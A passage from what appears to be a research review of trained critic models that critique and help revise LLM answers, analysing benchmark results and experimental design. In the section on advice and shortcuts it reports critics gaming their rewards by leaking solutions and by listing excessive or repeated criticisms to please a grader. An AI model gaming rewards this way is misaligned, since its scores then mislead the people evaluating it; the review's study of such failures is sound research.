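They also used the critic to help train the actor, by collecting correct revisions of the actor's failed answers and adding them to its training data. The resulting actor scored 75.5% on GSM8K without the critic and 75.8% with it. On MATH, the critic raised the actor's accuracy from 31.3% to 31.4%. Training on the revisions seems to have already given the actor the improvement that the critic could make to a single answer.

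On MuSiQue, Polezhaev and colleagues trained the actor until it stopped improving, at 49.7% success. They then froze it and trained a new critic on it, which raised success to 63.6%. This is some of the best evidence that a critic can add something that more training of the actor doesn't. But the actor's prompt allowed it only 60 words of reasoning before each action, while the critic could write up to 512 tokens, so the critic may have been doing reasoning that the actor had no room for. Letting the trained actor write equally long notes to itself would test this.

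Xie and colleagues do not report a comparison between CTRL and training Qwen2.5-Coder directly on the 18,820 problems, so it is unknown whether direct training would have helped as much.

### Advice, solutions and shortcuts

A critic rewarded when the actor's revision is correct can earn that reward without criticising. If the actor will copy a solution, the safest way for the critic to earn the reward is to write one. Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on mathematics and found that, after a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote solutions that the actor could follow directly.

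They argue that this is less likely when the agent still has to gather information, though they accept that tool use doesn't rule it out. In two of their own web-search examples, the critic's advice was the exact title of the right paper, given as the final answer. The agent had already found that paper, but the advice was still useful because the agent might otherwise have kept searching.

Tang and colleagues filtered the critic's first training examples for leaked answers, but this offers limited protection because reinforcement learning can reward leaks later. The controls described earlier, such as testing how well the critic solves the problems itself and removing answers from its critiques, are also needed after training.

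A critic can also exploit the grader. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded models for critiques that covered the same points as human ones. The models learned to list far too many criticisms and, under a stricter measure, to repeat the same criticism. Their reward rose while their performance fell. Rewarding the revision instead avoids this but can still favour revisions that merely score well with the judge. Yu and colleagues reduced that risk by training with one judge and testing with another, as well as with people and answer keys. Kim and colleagues reward a critique only if it names a real weakness, the actor acts on it, and the revision improves in that respect.

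Test results are harder to game than a judge's scores, but they reward a critic only for what the tests measure. With CTRL's critic, 16.6% of the actor's programs on LiveCodeBench timed out, up from 10.5% without a critic. The critic's advice may be one reason. One published critique recommends replacing a single pass through a string with nested loops over every substring, which are easier to get right but much slower.

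Accuracy can improve even when the critic can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues paired their 7B critics with a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on TheoremQA, a set of questions from mathematics, science and finance. The actor scored 21.6% alone. It scored 29.8% with a critic trained only with supervised fine-tuning, although that critic judged just 24.4% of answers correctly, about what it would get by approving everything. Training the critic with Critique-RL more than doubled the share of answers it judged correctly, to 51.1%, but raised the actor's accuracy by only another 0.6 points. Most of the gain probably came from giving a reasoning model a second attempt.

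Changing the actor is therefore a good test, provided that an untrained critic is also tested with the new actor. Polezhaev and colleagues paired the critic trained on the original Qwen3-4B agent with the trained version of that agent. It added only 2.0 points on MuSiQue, compared with 13.9 for the critic trained on the trained agent. Much of the first critic's advice may have covered what the agent had since learned.

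The same critic raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a much larger model, from 38.6% to 51.0%, while an untrained critic lowered it to 34.4%. Habits peculiar to the 4B agent can't explain that gain. Part of it might come from the grading, because MuSiQue accepts only answers that match a reference almost word for word, and a critic trained on that rule could raise any agent's score by correcting how it phrases answers. When the agents had to search Wikipedia instead of a supplied set of passages, a critic trained for that setting raised Kimi K3's success rate by 6.2 points, but Qwen3.8-27B's by only 0.8.

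## Does a larger critic or a larger reviser help more?

Using a larger model is the simplest way to get a better critic, but in most experiments so far, scores rise more when the larger model is the reviser instead. This is partly because the reviser writes the final answer, so a larger one can do better without using the critique.

### Changing one role at a time

Yang and colleagues studied self-refinement pipelines by giving the three roles to separate models and changing the size of one while keeping the other two at the largest size. They used six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion. The tasks were planning a day of meetings, summarising news articles (CNN/DailyMail), solving logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), speeding up programs (PIE) and writing a missing sentence in a story (CollaboSentGen).

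The table shows how many points separated the best and worst scores as each role changed size:

| Benchmark | Models | First answer | Critic | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | Qwen3 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Meeting Planning | Gemma 3 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Qwen3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Gemma 3 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Qwen3 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
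| ZebraLogic | Gemma 3 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| PIE | Qwen3 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| PIE | Gemma 3 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| CollaboSentGen | Qwen3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| CollaboSentGen | Gemma 3 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The critic's size made the least difference in every row. The reviser's size made the most difference with Qwen3, but with Gemma 3 the model that wrote the first answer mattered more on three of the five benchmarks.

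Some of the range in scores across critics is probably due to chance, because even equally good critics will not get identical scores. If any two critics led to different outcomes on 10% of 500 programs, six equally good critics would typically show a range of about 2.5 points, so the 4-point range on PIE may be mostly noise. The number of programs is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues say they used 500, but a difference of 37.5 points would then be 187.5 programs, so they must have rounded the scores or counted a different number of programs.

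The critics on PIE were also all given a misleading sample critique in their prompt. It faults a program for recounting a list at every step, which the original slow program does but the optimised program under review does not. Sharing this example may have made their critiques more alike.

Yang and colleagues rated samples of critiques by the smallest and largest Qwen3 critics. On ZebraLogic, 64% of the 0.6B critic's critiques and 70% of the 32B critic's were not misleading. The larger critic's main advantage was finding more errors. In one meeting plan, both critics flagged a 60-minute meeting that should have lasted 75 minutes, but only the larger one flagged another meeting that began before the person was available.

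A Meeting Planning plan scores zero if it breaks any constraint, so a reviser that fixed only the errors the critique listed would have needed the larger critic. Yet accuracy varied by only nine points across all the Qwen3 critics. Either the 32B reviser often found errors the critique left out, or it often failed to use the fuller critique.

### Small revisers spoil good answers

When the 32B model wrote the first answers and critiques, revision lowered the score in 12 of 30 combinations of benchmark and reviser size. None of the 12 involved a 14B or 32B reviser. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8B as the largest Qwen3 model, then with 14B as the largest, and also with Gemma 3. In every version, revision lowered the score only when the reviser was smaller than the model that wrote the first answer.

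A 0.6B reviser has to write out the whole answer again, including the parts that a much better model got right. Some of the 50-point range across revisers on PIE therefore comes from small revisers damaging good programs, rather than from large revisers making better use of critiques.

Yang and colleagues inspected 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser made an answer worse and the 32B reviser, given the same critique, did better. In 41 cases, the critique was not misleading, but the small reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it. In the other nine, the small reviser followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored.

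The 41 cases don't show that sound critiques are especially risky. If about 70% of the 32B critic's critiques are sound, as on ZebraLogic, most failures will follow a sound critique even if critique quality makes no difference to the reviser. The 50 cases also can't show how often such failures happen, because Yang and colleagues selected only failures.

### A tiny critic against no critic

Yang and colleagues also compared a loop that used the 0.6B critic with their no-critique version, and averaged the difference over the sizes of the other models:

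| Benchmark | Gain from the 0.6B critic, averaged over first-answer models | Gain from the 0.6B critic, averaged over revisers |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| PIE | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| CollaboSentGen | 3.7 | 4.0 |

They conclude that the benefit cannot come solely from additional computation. But the critique is itself additional computation, and the experiment included no generic or shuffled critique to separate the effect of the critique's content from its other effects.

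The token limit and the prompts make this a serious problem. Each model could write at most 700 tokens, so adding a critic gave the system up to 700 more for reasoning. On ZebraLogic, the example in the first prompt goes straight from the clues to the completed grid, while the example critique works through the clues one by one. A critique could therefore help by supplying reasoning that the first prompt discouraged.

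All the models also used greedy decoding. If a reviser gets a finished answer without a critique, the most probable continuation may be a copy of that answer, and almost any comment could make a different continuation more probable.

The gains hardly depended on how capable the critic was. On PIE, adding the 0.6B critic raised the score by 9 to 11 points, while changing the critic's size moved it by at most 4. On ZebraLogic, the figures were about 8 and 3.9. If the gain came mainly from accurate diagnoses, we would expect a critic fifty times larger to add more than that. The results fit better with a benefit that any critic provides, such as room to reason or a reminder to check the constraints. In the shuffled-critique experiment on WritingBench, generic advice added almost nothing to a second pass, but it might help more on puzzles that need step-by-step checking.

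A small critic uses little computation. If computation per token is proportional to model size, replacing a 32B critic with a 0.6B one saves about a third of the computation in a loop whose other two models are 32B. Removing the small critic as well saves less than 1% more. A useful further test would be to have the 32B reviser write 700 tokens of its own notes before revising.

### Giving different revisers the same critique

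Kim and colleagues ran similar swaps on 1,000 WritingBench tasks. They first gave the same draft and reviser a critique from a smaller or a larger critic. Then they gave the same draft and critique to a smaller or a larger reviser. A judge model rated each critique by itself, and separately rated how well the revision followed it. The figures are changes on a 10-point scale when the larger model replaced the smaller one:

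| Swap | Critique quality | Adherence | Improvement in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 8B → 32B, Qwen3-4B revising | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, Qwen3-8B revising | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, Qwen3-32B revising | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, Llama 3B revising | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, Llama 8B revising | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
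| Reviser 4B → 32B, Qwen3 | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Reviser 8B → 32B, Qwen3 | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Reviser 3B → 70B, Llama | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Reviser 8B → 70B, Llama | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics wrote higher-rated critiques every time, but the revisions improved by at most 0.15 points. The two smaller Qwen3 revisers followed the 32B critic's advice less closely than the 8B critic's. Kim and colleagues give examples in which the larger critic's advice required several coordinated changes, or details that the reviser could not look up, such as how the drivers in two brands of earphones differ.

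For the same starting reviser, switching to a larger reviser added about two to six times as much as switching to a larger critic, but the swaps don't show how much of the larger reviser's gain came from the critique. A 32B model may write a better essay than a 4B model even without a critique. Running the larger revisers without one would have measured this, but Kim and colleagues did not do so.

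*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* compares revision with and without feedback. On deliberately damaged responses, feedback raised the success rate of the large reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, much less than that of the small one, Qwen3-8B. But Gemini 3 Flash already fixed 86% of the problems without feedback. Feedback fixed about 68% of the remaining problems for Gemini 3 Flash and 61% for Qwen3-8B.

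The gap was wider with feedback that people had given in real conversations. The large reviser rose from 70% to 89%, which is 63% of the possible improvement, and the small one rose from 26% to 53%, which is 36%. These figures are rough because the judge agreed only weakly with human markers on these conversations. A larger reviser can therefore make better use of feedback and still gain fewer percentage points from it.

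### How many programs are behind CTRL's percentages?

Before training their critic, Xie and colleagues tried out Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on CodeContests. The critics read the results of running each program, and the same model wrote and revised the program. Xie and colleagues report the percentage change in the number of problems solved:

| Model that writes and revises | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
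|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33.33% | +22.22% | −11.11% |
| 14B | −9.09% | −9.09% | +9.09% |
| 32B | 0.00% | +30.00% | +50.00% |

These results seem to contradict the finding that a critic's size hardly matters. But every figure in the top row is a multiple of one ninth, and the other rows contain only multiples of one eleventh and one tenth. The models therefore probably solved just 9, 11 and 10 problems before revision. Converting the percentages back gives these changes:

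| Model that writes and revises | Solved at first | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 9 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| 14B | 11 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 32B | 10 | 0 | +3 | +5 |

The loss of a third amounts to only three programs. Even if revision broke those three and fixed none, a McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25, which is not statistically significant. Only the gain of five is well supported, because it matches the larger experiment, in which critiques based on test output raised accuracy from 7.88% to 11.76%.

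Xie and colleagues infer that a critic weaker than the model it criticises usually lowers performance. But of the three such pairs in their table, one solved one fewer problem, one solved the same number and one solved three more.

The column totals are changes of −4, +4 and +5 for the three critics, so moving from the 14B critic to the 32B one solved one more problem. The row totals are −2, −1 and +8 for the three actors. Even in these results, the size of the revising model mattered at least as much as the size of the critic.

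### Small critics for a large agent

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Actor-Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, froze a large actor, Claude Sonnet 4, and compared critics, most of them much smaller. The actor worked as a customer-service agent on τ-bench and as a travel planner on UserBench. Before the actor changed a booking or made a recommendation, the critic checked the proposed action against the company's policies or the traveller's preferences, and the actor revised it. Checking first matters because the agent can't cancel a customer's flight and then try again.

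| Critic | τ-bench success | UserBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.2% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.3% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.5% | 41.8 |

Larger Qwen3 critics did better on both benchmarks, but the differences were small. On τ-bench, replacing the 4B critic with the 32B one produced 28 more successes in 825 attempts.

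Claude was the least useful critic despite being the most capable model. One likely reason is that it was reviewing its own actions, and a model that has misread a policy may misread it again when checking. The result is therefore evidence against self-critique rather than against large critics. Testing a different large model as critic would help separate the effect of self-critique from the effect of the critic's size.

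Jiang and colleagues did not test having the actor reconsider each action without a critique, so the gains over having no critic include the benefit of a second look. That benefit can't easily explain the differences between the critics, because the actor got a second look with all of them.

### Size and training are separate advantages

The fine-tuned 8B critic had one more success on τ-bench than the 32B critic without fine-tuning, and scored three points higher on UserBench. Its training examples came from tasks that the actor had failed at least twice in five attempts alone, then completed all five times with a critic. The 8B critic therefore learned from advice that had worked with this actor. The UserBench examples also came from the same kinds of trips as the test, so the critic, unlike the actor, had practice at the task.

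Other experiments with frozen actors show the same pattern:

- On WritingBench, Kim and colleagues trained an 8B critic with three different rewards. Its critiques raised the score by 1.90, 2.11 or 2.78 points out of 100, depending on the reward, while an untrained 120B critic raised it by 1.49.
- On CodeContests, Qwen2.5-Coder reached 10.67% after one critique from GPT-4o and 11.76% after one from the trained 32B critic, although GPT-4o solves far more of the problems by itself.
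- Yu and colleagues found that their trained 7B critic, based on LLaMA-2, led to better revisions than the untrained 70B model from the same family.

Size can still matter. GPT-4o was a better critic than the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, whose critiques brought accuracy only to 8.36%. Large models can also help during training. In the WritingBench experiment, the 120B model that was a mediocre critic provided the small critic's rewards by scoring its work. The small critic may therefore owe much of its success to the large model's judgement.

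*Prompt Codebooks (2026)* reports a case in which a smaller critic did much worse. Its critic helps improve a prompt instead of a single answer, so a bad suggestion can affect many later answers. Replacing a trained 8B critic with a 3B one lowered the average score by 9.52 points, while leaving the 8B critic untrained lowered it by 4.44. If the 3B critic was also untrained, its smaller size accounts for the other 5.08 points, so size and training mattered about equally.

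The findings are therefore compatible. Making an untrained critic larger usually helps a little, and training it for the task and the actor can help as much or more. Many comparisons that seem to show a large effect of size also change the reviser, the critic's training, or the information the critic receives, or they use only a few problems.

### Choosing an actor that can reveal the difference

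A weak reviser can make a good critic look no better than a poor one. Take the earlier example of critic A, which writes a pointed critique a quarter of the time, and critic B, which does so three quarters of the time. The difference between their repair rates is half the difference between what the actor does with a pointed critique and what it does with a vague one. With invented repair rates for three actors:

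| Frozen actor | Repairs after a pointed critique | Repairs after a vague critique | With critic A | With critic B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 5% | 6.25% | 8.75% | 2.5 points |
| Middling | 80% | 30% | 42.5% | 67.5% | 25 points |
| Very strong | 95% | 90% | 91.25% | 93.75% | 2.5 points |

Every row uses the same critics. If the two critics' outcomes are independent, then by the sample-size formula from the benchmark design, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them requires about 70 wrong answers with the middling actor and about 1,700 with either of the other actors.

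A very strong actor makes the difference between critics hard to see, because it repairs most errors without good advice and makes fewer errors to begin with. At 95% accuracy, collecting 1,700 wrong answers would take about 34,000 questions. Kim and colleagues' results may show both effects. The 32B critic's advantage over the 8B critic was 0.06 points with the 4B reviser, 0.09 with the 8B and 0.02 with the 32B, though differences this small could be noise.

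In an extreme case from *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues asked models to multiply five-digit numbers under unfamiliar rules based on hexadecimal arithmetic. No model got above 20% after ten attempts, even though the critic had the worked solution. The critic understood the rules imperfectly, but the models also did worse than its feedback should have allowed. Ranking critics on this task would probably show little difference between them.

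Researchers can test whether a reviser benefits from accurate critiques before using it to compare critics. On a separate set of questions, they can give it accurate critiques that don't reveal the answer, written by people or by a model with the answer key. They can then compare how often it fixes wrong answers after these critiques and after generic advice. If the two rates are close, a tie between critics on the main test is weak evidence that the critics are equally good. The check should also include correct answers paired with mistaken critiques, because a reviser that follows every comment will make false alarms look more harmful than they are.

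Kim and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B as their main actor partly because it could revise usefully and still had room to improve. This choice makes differences between critics easier to detect, but also larger than they would be with many other actors. Testing a second actor, such as GPT-4o in the CTRL experiments, helps show how well the ranking of critics holds for other actors. Anyone choosing a critic for a working system should compare critics using the actor the system will use, even if the differences turn out to be small.

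## What changes when the actor is trained too?

Training the actor as well makes it much harder to tell where an improvement came from. The actor gives better first answers and learns to use critiques, while the critic adapts to the changing actor. In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to be both solver and critic in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The critic gives advice after each failed attempt, and the solver tries again. During training, the share of retries that succeeded rose from about 26% to about 60%, while the solver's own success rate rose from about 40% to above 90%. More retries may have succeeded because the advice improved, or because the solver became better at the tasks or more likely to follow advice.

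### Crossing old and new models

One way to separate these effects is to keep copies of the actor and critic from before training and test every pairing of old and new. Suppose the test gives these accuracies, which are invented:

| Actor | First answer | Revised with old critic | Revised with new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| New | 68% | 73% | 79% |

The new pair is 13 points better than the old pair. Replacing only the critic adds 4 points, and replacing only the actor adds 7. The remaining 2 points appear only when both change:

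79 − 73 − 70 + 66 = 2

This remainder, called the interaction, is the extra benefit the new critic brings to the actor it was trained with.

The old critic adds 6 points with the old actor and 5 with the new one, which leaves fewer wrong answers to repair. If revision breaks no right answers, the old critic gets 15% of the old actor's errors fixed and 16% of the new actor's, so the smaller gain does not mean the critic has become less useful.

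The new actor's 7-point gain combines better first answers with better use of critiques. Having the new actor revise the old actor's first answers would separate the two. A full test would cover all eight combinations of old and new models for the first answer, the critique and the revision. It would also need many questions, because detecting a 2-point interaction takes roughly twice as many as detecting a 2-point difference between two conditions. The interaction is calculated from four noisy accuracies instead of two.

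*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the reverse of the frozen-actor experiment, in which a solver learns from a frozen critic's feedback. Only the form of the feedback varies, so that form can explain differences between the trained solvers.

### A model that learns to correct itself

The simplest design has no separate critic. In SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024), a model answers a question, reads a fixed instruction to look for errors, and answers again. It does this both during training and afterward, without a critique to guide the second answer. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, with a bonus when the second answer improves on the first. Without the bonus, the model could do just as well by getting the first answer right and repeating it. An early stage of training also keeps the first answers close to the original model's, so the model has to correct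 them to get the reward.

*ReCrit* points out the same weakness in rewarding only the final answer: a model that was right all along gets the same reward as one that corrected a mistake. Its training also randomly varies whether the comment between the two answers opposes the first answer, supports it or is neutral, so a model that agrees with every comment will often lose reward.

Learning to judge answers can help a model even if it never revises. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixes ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems with exercises in judging solutions. The resulting 4B model scored 59.0 on a version of LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than a model trained only on the programming problems. Training only on the judging exercises did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the exercises are useful only as a supplement.

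### Critiques that train an actor to answer alone

Critiques can also help during training without being used afterward. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this kind called Critique-GRPO. An actor trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail. In that case, Critique-GRPO shows the actor critiques of its failed attempts, has it revise the attempts, and adds some of the revisions to the training data. Training changes only the actor's weights, and the reward depends on whether an answer is right.

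These are the actor's average scores on eight reasoning benchmarks, answering alone:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only that the answer is wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, full critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B scores 5.9 points higher when trained with Critique-GRPO than with GRPO. Zhang and colleagues added their changes one at a time, and introducing critiques and revisions contributed only 0.6 points. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to words in the revisions that the actor would have been unlikely to write by itself. This breakdown probably understates the value of critiques, since the extra weight applies to revisions that the critiques helped to produce.

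The bare-verdict row is a better control because the actor still revises its failed answers but gets no advice. Full critiques beat it by 2.5 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 with Qwen3-8B. But nearly three quarters of the 2.5 points come from two small competition sets, where the actor solved three more problems out of 40 on one and two more out of 30 on the other.

Full critiques had a much clearer effect on the revisions themselves. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. It corrected at least one answer on 7% of these questions when told only that its answers were wrong, and on 55% when given full critiques. GPT-4o wrote the critiques in Qwen2.5-7B's main training run and may have revealed parts of the solutions. But a stronger critic isn't essential, since Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it trained on its own critiques.

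A tiny pilot in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) also suggests that critiques can get learning started. It used four logic puzzles that a 7B model had failed 64 times each. GRPO alone solved one of them by chance. When the model also criticised its wrong answers while seeing the solution, it solved two of the other three. Each method had only one run.

ICRL trains the critic too, using the same weights for both roles. The solver's reward is its success at the task. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the next attempt succeeds, and otherwise whatever improvement there was in the solver's score. Lin and colleagues then remove the critique from the prompt and train the solver on the improved attempt as if it had had no help. Each word in that attempt gets the weight

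w = P(word without the critique) / P(word with the critique)

with an upper limit of 2. Suppose the solver has been trying to cool an apple in the sink, and the critic tells it to use the fridge. If the advice raises the probability of the word "fridge" from 30% to 60%, the word gets a weight of 0.5. If it raises the probability from 1% to 80%, the weight is close to zero.

ICRL's weighting is almost the opposite of Critique-GRPO's. ICRL gives less weight to words the solver would not have written without help, while Critique-GRPO gives more weight to unfamiliar ones. Each method did better with its own weighting than without it. ICRL's weighting may avoid teaching behaviour that makes sense only with a critique in view, but it may also slow learning from the most surprising advice. On five mathematics benchmarks, ICRL's solver averaged 75.3% alone, compared with 73.3% for Critique-GRPO with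 self-written critiques and 68.3% for GRPO. The methods differ in too many other ways for these results to settle which weighting is better.

Lin and colleagues also kept the trained 8B solver fixed and swapped critics. WebShop is a simulated shopping site:

| Critic | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | Average critique length on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 76.0% | – |
| Jointly trained 8B | 95.0% | 78.5% | 57 tokens |
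| Untrained 20B | 95.0% | 79.0% | 922 tokens |
| Untrained 32B | 94.5% | 80.0% | 527 tokens |

The trained critic is much more concise, but it doesn't produce clearly better results than critics that never adapted to this solver. The comparison doesn't include an untrained 8B critic, so we can't tell how much training helped. The critics also comment only after a known failure, so part of every gain comes from correctly telling the solver that it failed and letting it try again.

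*Natural Language Actor-Critic* uses a related approach for agents that can't undo their actions. Its critic learns to write a short summary of what it predicts will happen after an action, and uses that prediction to explain what is wrong with the action. The model revises the action, then learns to choose the revised one on its first try.

### Training the actor and critic as a pair

*Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (Yuan and Xie, 2025) introduces DPSDP, which trains an actor and a critic to work together. Both models first imitate critiques and revisions by a more capable model. They then learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better output in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. The better output is a right answer for the actor and, for the critic, the critique that more often leads to a right revision.

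The critic's pairs come from revisions by the starting actor, not the trained one. The critic therefore learns what helped the starting actor, even though both models change. This is simpler than repeated joint updates, but the critic doesn't adapt as the actor improves.

The finished system, which requires the critic, produces five answers in sequence and takes a vote. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 58.2% to 63.2% with a Ministral model, from 55.8% to 58.4% with Llama 3.1, and from 60.4% to 62.0% with Qwen2.5. The natural baseline would be a vote over five independent answers by the trained actor, since Mirzaei's experiment showed that voting alone can produce gains of this size.

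Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, describe Bi-NAC, which tries to anticipate how the actor will respond to a critic. With φ for the critic's weights, θ for the actor's and J for the chance that the revised answer is right, the aim is

maximise J(φ, θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) is the best actor for critic φ

Since both models have the same goal, the nested form is mathematically equivalent to choosing the best actor and critic together. It can only change how training reaches that pair. In practice, it adds a term to the critic's objective that compares the current actor with an approximation of the best one.

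Their ablation on MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-1B is the nearest published case to the crossed design, although they trained each version separately instead of recombining saved models. The first-answer accuracies and the fix and break rates below follow from the changes they report:

| Critic | Actor | First answer | Final answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 25.8% | 35.4% | 16% | 10% |
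| Trained | Untrained | 29.2% | 38.0% | 23% | 25% |
| Fixed generic sentence (SCoRe) | Trained | 32.2% | 39.6% | 26% | 32% |
| Trained | Trained, without the extra term | 32.2% | 41.8% | 28% | 30% |
| Trained | Trained, with the extra term | 35.2% | 46.6% | 33% | 28% |

The full method's final accuracy is 11.2 points higher than the untrained pair's. Better first answers account for 9.4 of those points, and a larger gain from revision accounts for only 1.8. The full method corrects twice as large a share of wrong first answers as the untrained pair does, but it also changes nearly three times as large a share of right answers to wrong ones.

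Ordinary reinforcement learning without feedback brought the same actor to 36.6%, so the better first answers don't seem to require a critic. The full system still scores 10 points higher than that actor. Much of this lead could come from learning to use a second pass, since the SCoRe version gains 7.4 points from revision when given only a generic sentence.

The second row also shows how noisy these figures may be. An untrained actor's first answers should be equally accurate whichever critic reads them afterwards, yet their accuracy differs by 3.4 points between the two rows. That difference is larger than the 2.6-point gain in final accuracy from training the critic.

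A cleaner comparison starts from equally accurate first answers. When both systems used Qwen3-1.7B and began at 62.4% on MATH-500, one revision brought the untrained system to 65.6% and Bi-NAC to 70.2%. Better first answers therefore can't explain Bi-NAC's larger gain, but a better reviser still could.

It is unclear whether the actor and critic need separate weights. Yuan and Xie found that a single model trained for both roles struggled on harder benchmarks, while Singh and colleagues got 46.8% with one model and 46.6% with two.

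### Do critiques go out of date?

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, argue that a fixed critic becomes less useful as the actor's mistakes change. Their method, ECHO, has the critic write eight critiques of each attempt, after seeing its official score, and the actor tries again with each one. The actor learns from the new scores. With s0 and s1 for the scores before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

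ln((1.1 − s0) / (1.1 − s1))

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. The critic is therefore rewarded more for finding the last faults in a good attempt than for an equal improvement to a poor one.

To check that the critiques did more than prompt another try, Li and colleagues compared eight critiqued attempts with eight fresh ones. The table gives the average change from the original attempt's score on WebShop and on SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments:

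| Benchmark | Stage of training | Fresh attempts | Attempts with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop | Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop | Late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld | Early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld | Middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld | Late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

Both methods use the same decoding budget, and the critiques clearly help. But fresh attempts are a weak baseline here because their scores are averaged. The usual benefit of sampling is being able to choose the best attempt, and a system that can see official scores could keep the best of the eight. The experiment also didn't include a generic critique, so we can't tell whether the gains came from specific advice or whether a general reminder would have helped as much.

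The critiques changed during training. On WebShop, a judge model classed 13% of early critiques as fine-grained and 42% of late ones. The judge also found that the actor resolved the issue a critique raised 75% of the time early in training and 95% late. Since the critic became more precise while the actor became better at following it, the larger late gain can't be credited to either change alone.

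To test whether updating the critic matters, Li and colleagues froze it and trained only the actor. These are the results with Qwen3-4B, including DeepSearch, a set of questions that require repeated searching:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

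The frozen critic clearly hurt performance on SciWorld, but it seems to have been frozen from the start and so never learned to criticise. If so, the result shows that training the critic helps, but not that a good critic becomes less useful as the actor changes. Testing that would require training a critic with an early actor, freezing it, and then continuing to train the actor.

Polezhaev and colleagues' search agent comes closer to that test. After training, the agent benefited much less from its original critic than from a new one.

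### A reward for advice that the actor can use

Kim and colleagues alternate between training the critic and training the actor. They reward the critic with TAIScore, which comes from a 120B judge model that reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. The judge rates whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed the critique, whether the revision improved in that respect, and whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which alone is used as the reward.

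The reward depends heavily on the judge, so Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 also score 800 of the revisions. When neither judge scored a pair of revisions as a tie, the two agreed on which was better 77.9% of the time. That is well above chance, but the critic could still learn preferences specific to the first judge.

The actor learns by DPO to prefer good revisions to its own first drafts. A judge that doesn't see the critiques chooses the revisions. Afterwards, the actor writes without a critic. These are Qwen3-8B's scores on WritingBench:

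| Critic used to produce the actor's training data | Actor's score alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, actor untrained | 72.33 | – |
| 8B, tailored to Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 | +2.29 |
| 8B, tailored to Qwen3-4B | 75.08 | +2.75 |
| 120B, untrained | 75.41 | +3.08 |
| 8B, tailored to this actor | 75.96 | +3.63 |
| 8B, updated as the actor changes | 76.72 | +4.39 |

All the tailored critics started from the same model and had the same amount of training, so the match between critic and actor plausibly matters. However, both other actors were smaller than Qwen3-8B. Testing a critic tailored to a larger actor would show whether the problem is the mismatch or training with a weaker actor.

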